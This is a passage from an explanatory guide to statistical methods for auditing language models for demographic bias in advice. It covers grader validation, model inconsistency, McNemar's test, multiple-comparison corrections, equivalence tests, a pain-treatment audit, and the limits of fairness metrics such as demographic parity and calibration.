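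On average, 34.4% of the variation in scores came from differences between calls that the models agreed on. Another 33.4% came from some models scoring consistently higher than others, and 32.2% from models reacting differently to particular calls. In a bias audit, the same grader scores the answers to both Emily and Greg, so a general tendency to score high or low cancels out. The grader's reactions to particular texts do not cancel. With *G* graders, the reliability of the comparison is roughly

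34.4 / (34.4 + 32.2/*G*),

or 0.52 with one grader, 0.76 with three and 0.88 with seven. In an audit these figures would probably be lower, because two answers to the same request differ less than two companies' earnings calls do. Averaging also can't remove a mistake that all the graders share. The newer and stronger models that Boustanifar and Mansouri tried disagreed less, but a substantial gap remained.

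### Validating a grader

An auditor can check a model grader in four steps, and should do so before looking at the gap between groups.

1. Hide the group. Replace names and pronouns in the answers, and leave out pairs that still reveal who was asking. The recommendations themselves must stay, since deleting every mention of parental leave would delete the bias. To find out whether a grader would be influenced by identity, the auditor can show it the same answer with different labels. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) offers a simple design, in which a model marks the same multiple-choice answer as right or wrong for users with different personas. Any change in the marks must come from the persona or from random variation.

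2. Swap the order. Grade each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and report how often the verdict depends on position, because averaging the two verdicts hides this.

3. Use several graders. Three from different companies are a reasonable start, and none should be a model under test. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in conversations of five or more turns, follows the second rule by having GPT-4o mini grade six other models. The auditor should choose the graders before seeing any results and report each one's gap as well as the average.

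4. Check a sample against people. For *FairI Tales* (2025), a study of bias in Indian contexts, three people independently judged 250 pairs of answers that a Llama model had graded. The researchers also compared Llama's choices with GPT-4o's on 1,000 pairs. If people and the grader agree on 90% of 250 randomly chosen pairs, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points, compared with ±8 for 50 pairs. High agreement can still mean little when bias is rare. If 98% of pairs contain no stereotype, a grader that always answers "no difference" will be right 98% of the time. The sample should therefore include plenty of pairs that the grader flagged, and the auditor should report agreement separately for flagged and unflagged pairs.

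The auditor needs a separate human check for each comparison between groups, since GPT-4o's good results on gender did not hold for Hispanic and white users. Knowing how often people agree with each other also helps. If two people agree on only 70% of pairs, a grader that agrees with each of them 70% of the time is doing about as well as another person would. If the grader does much worse for one group, people should score that comparison instead.

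## Separating group differences from the model's own inconsistency

A model might tell Emily to go to hospital with her chest pain but tell Greg, who has identical symptoms, to wait. Even if both answers are scored perfectly, the scores don't show whether the name caused the difference or the model is just inconsistent. Auditors measure that inconsistency with the instability floor, the share of repeat runs of the same request in which the answer changes.

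### How often models contradict themselves

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often models make different decisions when given the same invented hospital case more than once. For each of sixteen patients, the model judged urgency, ordered tests and then made decisions about admission, drugs and referral. They ran every case ten times with identical wording on their main model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions each time. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so the sixteen cases and six decisions gave 4,320 comparisons. The two answers differed in 374 of these, or 8.7% (95% confidence interval 5.6% to 11.7%).

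The floor varied widely by decision: 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care, 14.2% for admission and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs. The last figure may partly reflect a vague question, because the model received no criteria for caution. All ten runs agreed in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision, so the disagreement came only from the other 21.

Five more models had floors from 2.5% to 23.7%. Size did not predict the floor, since the two smallest models had the lowest and the highest.

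| Model | Floor at default settings | Floor at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 23.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.5% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.7% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.7% | not tested |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.5% | 0% |

Setting the temperature to 0 removed the floor for three of the four models that the researchers ran on their own computer. For gpt-oss-20b, which they accessed through a commercial service, it only cut the floor from 10.0% to 2.4%. Such services process many users' requests in batches, and rounding can differ between batches. The software that ran the two Claude models didn't let the researchers set the temperature or confirm the exact versions.

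Another remedy is majority voting, in which the auditor asks the same question five times and keeps the most common answer. This cut the main model's floor from 8.7% to 5.3%, a reduction of 39% (with an interval from 18% to 64%). Voting works well when a large majority of the model's answers already agree. If 90% of its answers are yes, two single answers differ 18% of the time, but two five-vote majorities differ only 1.7% of the time. If 50% are yes, voting doesn't help.

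Both remedies also change what the auditor is testing. Suppose a name moves the chance of a yes from 49% to 51%. At temperature 0 the model always gives the more likely answer, so the name changes the answer from no to yes every time, although a user at ordinary settings would hardly notice the difference. A name that moves the chance from 55% to 95% doesn't change the answer at temperature 0, but it matters a great deal to users at ordinary settings. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore advise auditors to use the same settings as the deployed system.

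Their own pilot shows how easily inconsistency can look like bias. It used four patients and one run of each version. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, changed 6 of 24 decisions, while repeating the original description word for word changed 5. The researchers had also reworded one instruction in the original version after the model declined to answer it. This was a second fault, because rewording alone can change answers, as Gan and colleagues found.

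Large effects are easy to distinguish from this noise. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) ran its baseline requests twice and found that the models' choices in triage dilemmas shifted by an average of 1.1 percentage points between runs. Adding an influence to the prompt shifted them by 15.0 points.

### Why a flip rate can hide a gap

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when the cue changes. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that checking whether the flip rate exceeds the floor set by the model's own inconsistency misses most modest biases.

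Let *p* be the probability that the model tells Greg to go to hospital, and *q* the probability that it tells Emily to go. Their answers differ if Greg gets a yes and Emily a no, or the reverse:

flip rate = *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*).

Two requests from Greg get different answers with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and two from Emily with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of these two floors is *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). Subtracting it from the flip rate leaves *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*², so

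flip rate = average floor + (*p* − *q*)².

A gap between groups raises the flip rate only by the square of the gap. Suppose the model sends Emily to hospital 30% of the time and Greg 40% of the time. The floor, which is how often two runs of the same prompt disagree, is 42% for Emily and 48% for Greg, an average of 45%. The flip rate between Emily and Greg is 45% + 0.10², or 46%, so a ten-point gap in medical advice raises it by only one point. Detecting that rise reliably would take roughly 19,500 cases, even if the auditor knew the floor exactly.

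Measuring the floor for only one group can hide a real difference between groups. Suppose the model sends Greg to hospital 60% of the time and Emily 70% of the time. Two runs with Greg's name would disagree 48% of the time (his floor), while a run with Greg's name and a run with Emily's would disagree 46% of the time (the flip rate). An auditor who had measured only Greg's floor would see fewer changes than the model's inconsistency predicts and might conclude that the name had no effect. To avoid this, the auditor should run both versions several times, in random order in case the provider updates the model partway through.

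### Counting which way the answers change

The gap reappears when the auditor counts the direction of the changes. With the 30% and 40% above, 500 cases with one answer per person would give about these totals:

| | Emily: go to hospital | Emily: wait |
|---|---|---|
| Greg: go to hospital | 60 | 140 |
| Greg: wait | 90 | 210 |

The answers differ in 230 cases. In 140 of them the model sends only Greg to hospital, and in 90 it sends only Emily. The difference of 50 cases out of 500 is the ten-point gap.

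McNemar's test checks whether such a split could be chance. It ignores the 270 cases in which both people got the same answer, since those give no information about direction. If the name has no effect, each of the other 230 is as likely to favour Emily as Greg, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(140 − 90)² / (140 + 90) = 10.9,

and a fair coin would produce a split at least this uneven about once in a thousand tries. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 16 points. The test needs only one answer per version of each case, and it doesn't require an estimate of the floor.

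*EQUITRIAGE*, an audit of how urgently models rate emergency patients, shows in real data that a model's flip rate can stay almost the same when its gender bias disappears. When the researchers swapped the patient's gender and name, DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in 12.0% of 9,346 pairs. In those pairs, it rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man. After the researchers removed name, age and gender, the flip rate was 11.9%, but the ratio fell to 1.00.

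The researchers decided in advance to treat flip rates below 5% as random variation, and all five models exceeded that threshold. However, a fixed threshold can't replace measuring how often a model's ratings change by chance. Nemotron-3-Super changed its rating in 43.8% of pairs with gender shown and in 63.5% with identity removed, so its high flip rate is poor evidence of gender bias. Gemini 3 Flash's flip rate fell from 11.7% to 0.5% when identity was removed, close to the 0.4% that the researchers measured by running 500 cases twice. The identity details therefore caused most of Gemini's changes.

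McNemar's test can miss effects that favour different groups in different cases. Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated audits in which one group's chance of a yes was up to ten percentage points higher in every case. The test detected this in 15% of simulated audits with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. They then made the shift favour one group in half the cases and the other group in the rest. With 300 cases, the flip rate was almost unchanged, but the test detected an effect in only 5% of audits. A model that advises women to go to hospital too often for stomach pain and too rarely for chest pain could therefore pass. An auditor can guard against this by naming the types of case in advance and testing each type separately, or by running each case many times under both names.

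### Cases and names as the units of analysis

Extra runs of one case can't stand in for extra cases, and an auditor who counts them as if they could will overstate the precision of the result. If each case has *m* runs and the answers within a case have a correlation of *ρ*, treating them as independent makes the variance of the average too small by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

*GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, ran 225 vignettes 30 times each. At temperature 0 the repeats were almost identical, so *ρ*, the correlation between answers to the same vignette, was close to 1. Treating all 6,750 answers as independent would have made the standard errors too small by a factor of about 5.5 (the square root of 30). *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) sampled 200 answers per vignette and clustered its standard errors by vignette, which allows for correlation between answers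 to the same vignette.

A simpler method is to average the gap within each case and then analyse only the case averages. Young and Matthews did this in their audit of pain treatment, using a sign-flip test. If race makes no difference, each case average is as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore reverses the signs in every possible combination, and the p-value is the share of combinations that give a result at least as far from zero as the real one. Six cases have only 64 combinations, so even if all six point the same way, the p-value cannot fall below 2/64, or 0.031, however many times each case is run.

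Audits also need more than one name per group, because the result can depend on the name chosen. When names signalled identity, Gemma 3 12B rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. Young and Matthews used two white male names, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. Other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white male name, the audit would have suggested that the model gave more weight to everyone else's pain. The researchers did not formally test the difference between the two names, so it may be due to chance.

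With more names, an auditor can estimate this variation by using random effects, which treat the names and cases as samples from larger populations:

answer = overall average + group effect + name effect + case effect + error.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict*, by Vohra and Ravikiran, uses a method that widens the interval for the group effect when results vary a lot between names within a group. The method can fail when there are few names, because each name belongs to only one race and the software may not be able to separate the effects of name and race. In one of their analyses, the interval was five times wider than in a sample a quarter of the size, so they switched to clustering.

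### Correcting for many comparisons

An audit with several groups, models and decisions can easily involve hundreds of tests. Even with 20 independent tests at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences, the chance of at least one false finding is 64%.

Holm's method limits the chance of any false finding. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and counts results as findings until one of these products exceeds 0.05. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. It ranks the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × rank / *m*, and counts that result and all those ranked before it as findings.

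Suppose four tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20. Under Holm's method, the first becomes 0.016 and passes, but the second becomes 0.06 and fails, so the auditors report one difference. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the original p-values with limits of 0.0125, 0.025, 0.0375 and 0.05, so the first three pass. Holm's method suits an audit with a few planned comparisons, where one false accusation would be especially harmful, while Benjamini-Hochberg suits a broad search whose findings someone will check again.

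Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024) show why the number of tests matters. In *Bias patterns in the application of LLMs for clinical decision support*, they found no significant differences between groups in an overall test, then compared the groups in pairs. Meditron, a medical model, was less likely to give Hispanic women pain medication on three tasks, while GPT-4 favoured Hispanic women on one of the same tasks. The two models may really differ, but many pairwise tests would often produce such contradictions by chance.

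### What a null result can rule out

Correction makes false findings rarer, but it also makes real differences harder to detect. An audit that finds no difference should state the smallest one it could have detected. For an 80% chance of detection at the 5% significance level, this is about 2.8 times the standard error. In a paired yes-or-no audit, the standard error is roughly √(flip rate / number of cases). With 500 cases, the smallest detectable gap is about 8.5 points at a flip rate of 46% and about 4 points at a flip rate of 10%, so an audit can detect smaller gaps when the model is more consistent.

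*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) checks claims that compressed models work as well as the originals. It calls a claim "underpowered for its own assertion" when the test had too few questions to support it.

An equivalence test addresses this problem directly. The usual version runs two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin that the auditor fixed in advance. The difference passes if its whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. Suppose an auditor decides that a salary gap under $1,000 is too small to matter:

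| Estimated gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $300 | −$190 to $790 | any gap is smaller than $1,000 |
| $300 | $900 | −$1,180 to $1,780 | inconclusive |
| $700 | $150 | $450 to $950 | a real gap, smaller than $1,000 |
| $2,000 | $400 | $1,340 to $2,660 | a real gap, larger than $1,000 |

The first two audits found the same gap, and neither result is statistically significant, but only the first rules out a gap large enough to matter. Auditors must base the margin, the largest gap they would accept, on a judgement about what matters to users. They must also set it before seeing the results, because almost any result would pass a margin chosen afterwards to fit it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports margins calculated from its own data and explains that these show only which effects the data exclude.

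An auditor can also check the whole analysis with a planted disparity, a difference of known size put into the data. Vohra and Ravikiran planted four disparities in their triage rankings:

| Planted | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the size of the planted disparities, so the analysis works, but it could not distinguish the two smallest from zero. The disputed penalties in rankings were about that small, so the equivalence tests are the stronger evidence in that dispute. Because the disparities were planted in the answers, this check also can't show whether the names had any effect on the model, and an audit would pass it even if they had none.

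### The pain-management audit

Young and Matthews applied most of these methods in a November 2026 audit. Racial and ethnic minority patients in the US receive less treatment for pain than white patients, and a model trained on medical text might repeat the pattern. They compared white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women, indicating identity with either a label or a name.

Study 1 gave six cases, such as a broken thigh and a migraine, to four open-weight models. Each model rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. In a pilot, the cases had included the patient's own rating, and the models repeated it in 61% to 100% of answers. Copied ratings would have been the same for every group, so the researchers replaced the patient's rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

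The audit compared each patient with a white man in the same case, using the same random seed, a number that fixes a model's random draws. No difference remained statistically significant after Holm's correction. The pain ratings were equivalent within one point, but with only six cases, the intervals for strong opioids could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points. The audit would miss a drop from 50% to 30% in strong opioids for Black patients, so it provides little reassurance about prescribing.

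Study 2 added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinical expert, and tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models now also decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. Of 1,386 comparisons across the study, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, and none remained significant after the false discovery correction.

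The equivalence tests are more informative than that count. The table gives the results for the 238 comparisons of each outcome on the Q-Pain cases.

| Outcome | Largest difference | Equivalent within the main margin | Equivalent within a tighter margin | Margin that covers all 238 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0.17 points | 238 (1 point) | 237 (0.25 points) | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 10.3 percentage points | 229 (10 percentage points) | 170 (5 percentage points) | 16.3 percentage points |
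| High dose | 9.7 percentage points | 222 (10 percentage points) | 118 (5 percentage points) | 15.7 percentage points |

A margin of one point is generous, since patients with chronic pain typically regard a change of about two points as important. But nearly all the ratings also passed with a margin of a quarter of a point, which is strong evidence that these models did not rate anyone's pain much lower because of race or sex.

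Six differences survived Holm's correction within a single configuration, all favouring Black patients and all from cases with stated labels. With reasoning switched on, for example, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash offered Black men an opioid 10.3 percentage points more often than white men. Patients labelled Black also received higher pain ratings than those labelled white in 15 of 17 configurations, by a median of 0.03 points. The models may respond to the word "Black" with extra care, but a 0.03-point difference in pain ratings has no clinical importance.

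The choice of model made a far larger difference. The white male reference patient received the high dose in 6% of answers from Gemma 3 12B and 93% from Llama 3.2 3B. With the same weights, Gemma recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than on the researchers' own computer. The two copies differed in numerical precision, software and prompt format, so the audit can't show which of these mattered. A result for one configuration may therefore not hold for another, although these differences are not discrimination.

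When these models read a short case in English and gave a brief structured answer, they did not rate pain noticeably lower for minority patients or women. On the Q-Pain cases, any gap in offering an opioid or choosing the high dose was probably below about 16 percentage points. The audit does not show that opioid decisions were free of bias, and it does not cover long medical records, dialect or open conversation. The researchers wrote their hypotheses after seeing the results of Study 1 and added its equivalence tests after a first draft, so the analysis is exploratory. Some of the null results are also weak evidence. Llama 3.2 3B, for instance, never changed its pain rating for any of the six original cases, whoever the patient was.

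### Why audits of other clinical tasks found differences

Some of the earlier findings concern older models. *Q-Pain* found differences by race and gender in GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had little of the later training that teaches models to avoid bias. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, an audit of three Chinese models, found that Qwen suggested women needed less pain medication. Young and Matthews found no such gap in newer Qwen models, but they also used different cases and questions, so the newer training may not be the reason.

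Other audits tested more kinds of identity. Mahmud Omar and colleagues' emergency audit of nine models included labels for housing, income and sexuality, and some of the largest differences it found involved these labels. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, the differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The sixfold increase in mental health referrals is also too large to be ordinary inconsistency. Young and Matthews cite another triage study in which homelessness, psychiatric history and substance use led to harmful changes in priority, but race, language and insurance did not. The range of identities tested can't fully explain why audits' results differ, because Omar and colleagues also found differences for patients labelled only as Black.

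Group differences also depend on the decision being tested. A broken thigh calls for strong pain relief whoever the patient is. Nine of the 17 configurations tested on the Q-Pain cases offered the white male patient an opioid in at least 95% of answers, which left almost no room for anyone else to receive one more often. Whether to refer an emergency patient for a mental health assessment is usually less obvious, which leaves more room for a stereotype to affect the answer.

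A short structured answer may also hide differences that a free-text answer would reveal. Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, compared free-text answers to medical questions and found that the language differed systematically by the patient's sex, age and ethnicity, though this does not necessarily mean that some patients received worse advice.

A model's settings can magnify a small effect. In *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) ran every model at temperature 0 and found gaps in emergency triage between patient groups defined by both sex and race. At that temperature, a slight shift in probability can change an answer completely. They used a paired test that accounts for the direction of changes, so random changes alone are unlikely to explain the gaps.

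The pain audit was less sensitive than some of the others. *EQUITRIAGE*, by the same two researchers, compared 9,346 pairs of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the woman the less urgent rating in about 765 pairs and the man in about 356, a net gap of 4.4 percentage points. The pain audit used the 50 Q-Pain cases, and half of its comparisons of high-dose prescribing could not rule out a gap of five points. It could easily have missed a bias as large as the one *EQUITRIAGE* found in triage.

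## Fairness metrics and where they fail for generated advice

After establishing that a gap is real, an auditor must measure it and judge whether it is unfair. Computer scientists have proposed many fairness metrics for this, formulas that compare a system's results across groups. They designed most of these metrics for systems that make decisions about people, such as software that scores loan applicants or criminal defendants. Advice often lacks something the formulas need, and a metric can then pass a biased model or fail an unbiased one.

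### The standard metrics

Suppose 1,000 people over 65 and 1,000 people under 30 describe their symptoms to a model, which advises each person to see a doctor or to wait. Doctors then examine all 2,000 and determine who needed to see a doctor.

| | Over 65 | Under 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Needed a doctor; advice was to go | 400 | 160 |
| Needed a doctor; advice was to wait | 100 | 40 |
| Did not need a doctor; advice was to go | 100 | 40 |
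| Did not need a doctor; advice was to wait | 400 | 760 |
| Share with advice to go | 50% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| Share of those with advice to go who needed it | 80% | 80% |

In the formulas below, *A* = 1 means the model advises seeing a doctor, *Y* = 1 means the person needs to see one, and *G* is the person's group, *a* or *b*.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to give the advice equally often in both groups:

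P(*A* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*A* = 1 | *G* = *b*).

The rates here are 50% and 20%, so the model fails the parity test. The impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher, is 0.40. Under the four-fifths rule, a guideline of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination. Some laws on hiring software require employers to publish the ratio. But the older users needed a doctor more often. To reach parity, the model would have to send more healthy young people to the doctor or tell more sick older people to stay home.

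Comparing error rates across groups takes into account whether people need a doctor. The false negative rate, P(*A* = 0 | *Y* = 1), is the share of people needing a doctor whom the model advises to wait. The false positive rate, P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 0), is the share of people not needing a doctor whom it advises to see one. Each rate should be the same in every group. In both groups, the model advises 20% of the people who need a doctor to wait, but among those who don't need one, it sends older users to the doctor four times as often as younger users.

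Calibration applies to models that state a probability. If *S* is the stated probability, then for every value *s*

P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *S* = *s*, *G* = *b*) = *s*.

Calibration requires that, among people whom the model gives a 30% chance of needing a doctor, 30% do need one, whatever their group. The closest equivalent for yes-or-no advice is predictive parity, which compares P(*Y* = 1 | *A* = 1) between groups. The model meets this criterion because 80% of the people it sends to the doctor in each group needed to go.

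Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, proposed a metric for individuals. A decision is fair to Greg if it would have been the same in a world where he belonged to another group:

P(*A*<sub>G←a</sub> = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*) = P(*A*<sub>G←b</sub> = 1 | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*).

Here *X* is what we know about Greg, and the arrow means that we set his group and let everything that depends on it change too. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) points out that changing the label alone does not produce such a counterfactual. If Greg had been born a woman, he might have had a lower previous salary, but a counterfactual pair gives Emily the same previous salary as Greg. The pair therefore tests only whether the label itself changes the advice.

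When answers are numbers, auditors use the mean gap, either in raw units such as dollars or standardised by dividing it by the standard deviation of the answers (Cohen's *d*).

### What the metrics need and advice lacks

| Metric | What it needs | What advice often lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | a decision, and groups with equal need | a single decision in a page of prose |
| Impact ratio | a decision with one clearly favourable outcome | agreement on which outcome is favourable |
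| Equal error rates | a known right answer | a right answer, for instance to "What salary should I ask for?" |
| Calibration | stated probabilities and outcomes from a real population | both, since few answers include a probability and few auditors learn what happened next |
| Counterfactual fairness | a causal model of how group membership affects a person's life | agreement on that model |
| Raw mean gap | a number in a meaningful unit | a number, if the advice is prose |
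| Standardised mean gap | a number and a stable standard deviation | stability, since the model's settings affect the spread |

In a counterfactual pair, two people with identical symptoms can be treated as having equal need, unless group membership is itself medically relevant. But the people are invented, so they don't represent a real population and have no health outcomes to show whether the advice was right.

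Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* that no general-purpose model can satisfy these metrics across all its uses, because each combination of task, population and personal attribute has its own requirements. They add that researchers rarely if ever regard zero disparity as enough to make a system fair. This is a strong argument against giving a chatbot one overall fairness score, but a much weaker one against auditing a single kind of advice. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend evaluations tied to a particular context.

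### Why a model cannot satisfy every metric

The doctor example satisfies predictive parity and has equal false negative rates, but its false positive rates differ. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows that they must differ when the first two conditions hold and one group needs the outcome more often than the other.

Let *p* be a group's base rate, here the share who need a doctor. Among *N* people, the model correctly sends *pN*(1 − FNR) to the doctor, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the share of its referrals that are correct, the number of needless referrals is that figure multiplied by (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who did not need a doctor gives the false positive rate:

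FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV (80%) and FNR (20%) but base rates of 50% and 20%, their false positive rates are 20% and 5%. Equalising the false positive rates would make either PPV or FNR unequal between the groups.

Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that COMPAS rated Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims matched the data, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Given those rates, if PPV and the false negative rate had been equal across the groups, the false positive rate would, by the formula, have been 1.63 times as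 high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities. Their three conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores across groups for people who need the outcome, and equal average scores across groups for people who do not. All three can hold at once only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

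The doctor example shows why. Let *u* be the average score of people who need a doctor and *v* the average score of those who do not, the same in both groups. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so

0.5 = 0.5*u* + 0.5*v* and 0.2 = 0.2*u* + 0.8*v*.

The only solution is *u* = 1 and *v* = 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can meet all three conditions approximately only if the groups' base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

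These results matter when an auditor analyses advice to real users, whose needs differ by group. The auditor then has to choose which metric to prioritise, and the choice should depend on which error does more harm. Missing a heart attack is worse than recommending a needless appointment, so equal false negative rates would be a sensible priority for advice about chest pain.

The impossibility theorems do not restrict most counterfactual audits. When every case appears once under the name Emily and once under the name Greg, and the right answer is the same for both, the base rates are equal by design. A model that ignores the names then has the same error rates and positive predictive value for both. An auditor therefore cannot use the theorems to excuse unequal error rates in such pairs.

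### A ratio that depends on the wording

Suppose a model advises 90% of men and 75% of women with the same symptoms to see a doctor. The impact ratio is 75/90, or 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor could equally count the advice to stay at home, which goes to 10% of men and 25% of women. The ratio is then 10/25, or 0.40, and the same model fails.

Everyone agrees that a callback from an employer is favourable, so audits of callbacks rarely have trouble deciding which outcome to count as favourable. Advice to see a doctor is harder to classify, because the visit may save a life, but it may also cost a day's pay and find nothing wrong. An auditor who can decide which outcome is favourable after seeing the data can also decide whether the audit finds bias.

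The difference is 15 percentage points whether the auditor counts "see a doctor" or "stay at home". The odds ratio also shows the same size of gap for both. Men's odds of hearing "see a doctor" are 90 to 10, or 9, and women's are 75 to 25, or 3, so the odds ratio is 3. For "stay at home" it is the reciprocal, 1/3. Neither measure comes with a threshold, so the auditor has to decide in advance how large a gap matters.

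The ratio is also unstable for rare outcomes. If a model recommends an expensive scan to 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio is 0.50, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. That gap could still be serious if the scan finds cancers, but it affects far fewer people than the 15-point gap that passed.

### Impact ratios in hiring

Gaebler and colleagues faced a related problem in their audit of applications for teaching jobs. They first calculated the impact ratio from GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants, which required choosing which rating from 1 to 5 would count as a pass. When only a 5 passed, the model selected women more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. When a 4 was enough, it selected white applicants more often, and men and women at nearly equal rates. When a 3 was enough, there was little difference between any of the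 groups. The estimates were imprecise, so some of this reversal may be due to chance.

In the supplement to the published version, which covers eleven models, Gaebler and colleagues found that almost every model could fail the four-fifths rule at some cutoff. Claude Instant gave no Black or Hispanic applicant a 5, so its ratio at that cutoff was zero. Some models were also stricter than others, so a 4 from a strict model is not comparable to a 4 from a lenient one.

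A bigger sample would make the ratio more precise but would not show its cause. If women in the applicant pool have more teaching experience, a fair model should select them more often. Gaebler and colleagues therefore used a correspondence experiment, which keeps the qualifications the same.

The supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025) converts the experiment's gaps in favour of women and applicants who were not white into hiring rates. These differ by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the strictest cutoffs. The pattern persisted when the researchers told GPT-3.5 to follow the government's anti-discrimination guidance, and when they replaced the racially diverse school district with a mostly white one. They suggest that later training intended to correct bias caused the pattern, but they did not test this.

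The researchers acknowledge that the experiment cannot detect a model that penalises people based on other clues in their applications. When they removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed. The remaining differences could reflect qualifications or bias based on those other clues. An employer therefore has a reason to use both the experiment, to test whether the name matters, and the impact ratio, to compare how often applicants from each group get through.

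### A standardised gap that grows by itself

Suppose a model recommends $3,000 more on average to men than to women, and its answers to each group have a standard deviation of $10,000. Cohen's *d* is then 0.30. If the company lowers the temperature and the standard deviation falls to $2,000, *d* rises to 1.50 even though the gap is still $3,000.

The rise in *d* does reflect a real difference: if the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man gets a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman 58% of the time before the change and 86% after it. But the average woman loses the same amount in both versions. If the company had also halved the gap to $1,500, *d* would still have risen, from 0.30 to 0.75, and an auditor who compared the two versions by *d* alone would report that the bias had worsened.

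The choice of standard deviation can also make a gap look tiny. Recommended salaries across jobs from cashier to surgeon might have a standard deviation of $50,000, and dividing the same $3,000 gap by that gives a *d* of 0.06.

Raw units avoid both problems and let readers judge the consequences. Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, gave 33 models the same request for investment advice, changing only "man" to "woman". The models advised women to put 1.8 percentage points less of their money into equity funds, which hold company shares, or $1,800 less on savings of $100,000. If shares earn four percentage points a year more than the alternative, a woman who follows the advice will have about 2% less after 30 years than a man who follows his.

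### Opposite verdicts from the same answers

Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, shows how much a fairness result can depend on the choice between levels and growth. The benchmark contains 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to invented Indian users who make the same request but differ in gender, caste, age, education and other details. The model had to give advice and estimate each user's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following that advice. Mahajan calls the sum of the three figures "total resources".

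| Total resources, in thousand rupees | Women | Men | Men's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average before advice | 165.4 | 264.7 | 99.3 (60.1%) |
| Average after advice | 263.6 | 386.9 | 123.3 (46.8%) |
| Median before advice | 25 | 27 | 2 (8%) |
| Median after advice | 100 | 120 | 20 (20%) |

By average levels, the model favours men both before and after the advice. The gap in rupees widens, which suggests that the advice adds to men's advantage. But the percentage gap narrows, because women's average resources grow by 59% and men's by 46%. An auditor who compared growth rates would conclude that the advice favours women. The medians reverse this again, since men's percentage lead rises from 8% to 20%. (Other averages in the paper imply leads of about 48% before the advice and 38% after, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the pattern is the same.)

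The starting figures are the model's guesses about people who had not stated their wealth, not advice, and no correct figures exist for invented users. Mahajan checked that the estimates rise and fall with regional measures such as economic output per person, but this does not show that the gap between men and women is realistic. Even if it were, a poor woman would have no reason to accept advice based on it. To isolate the advice, an auditor should state the same wealth and income in every request and compare what the model recommends.

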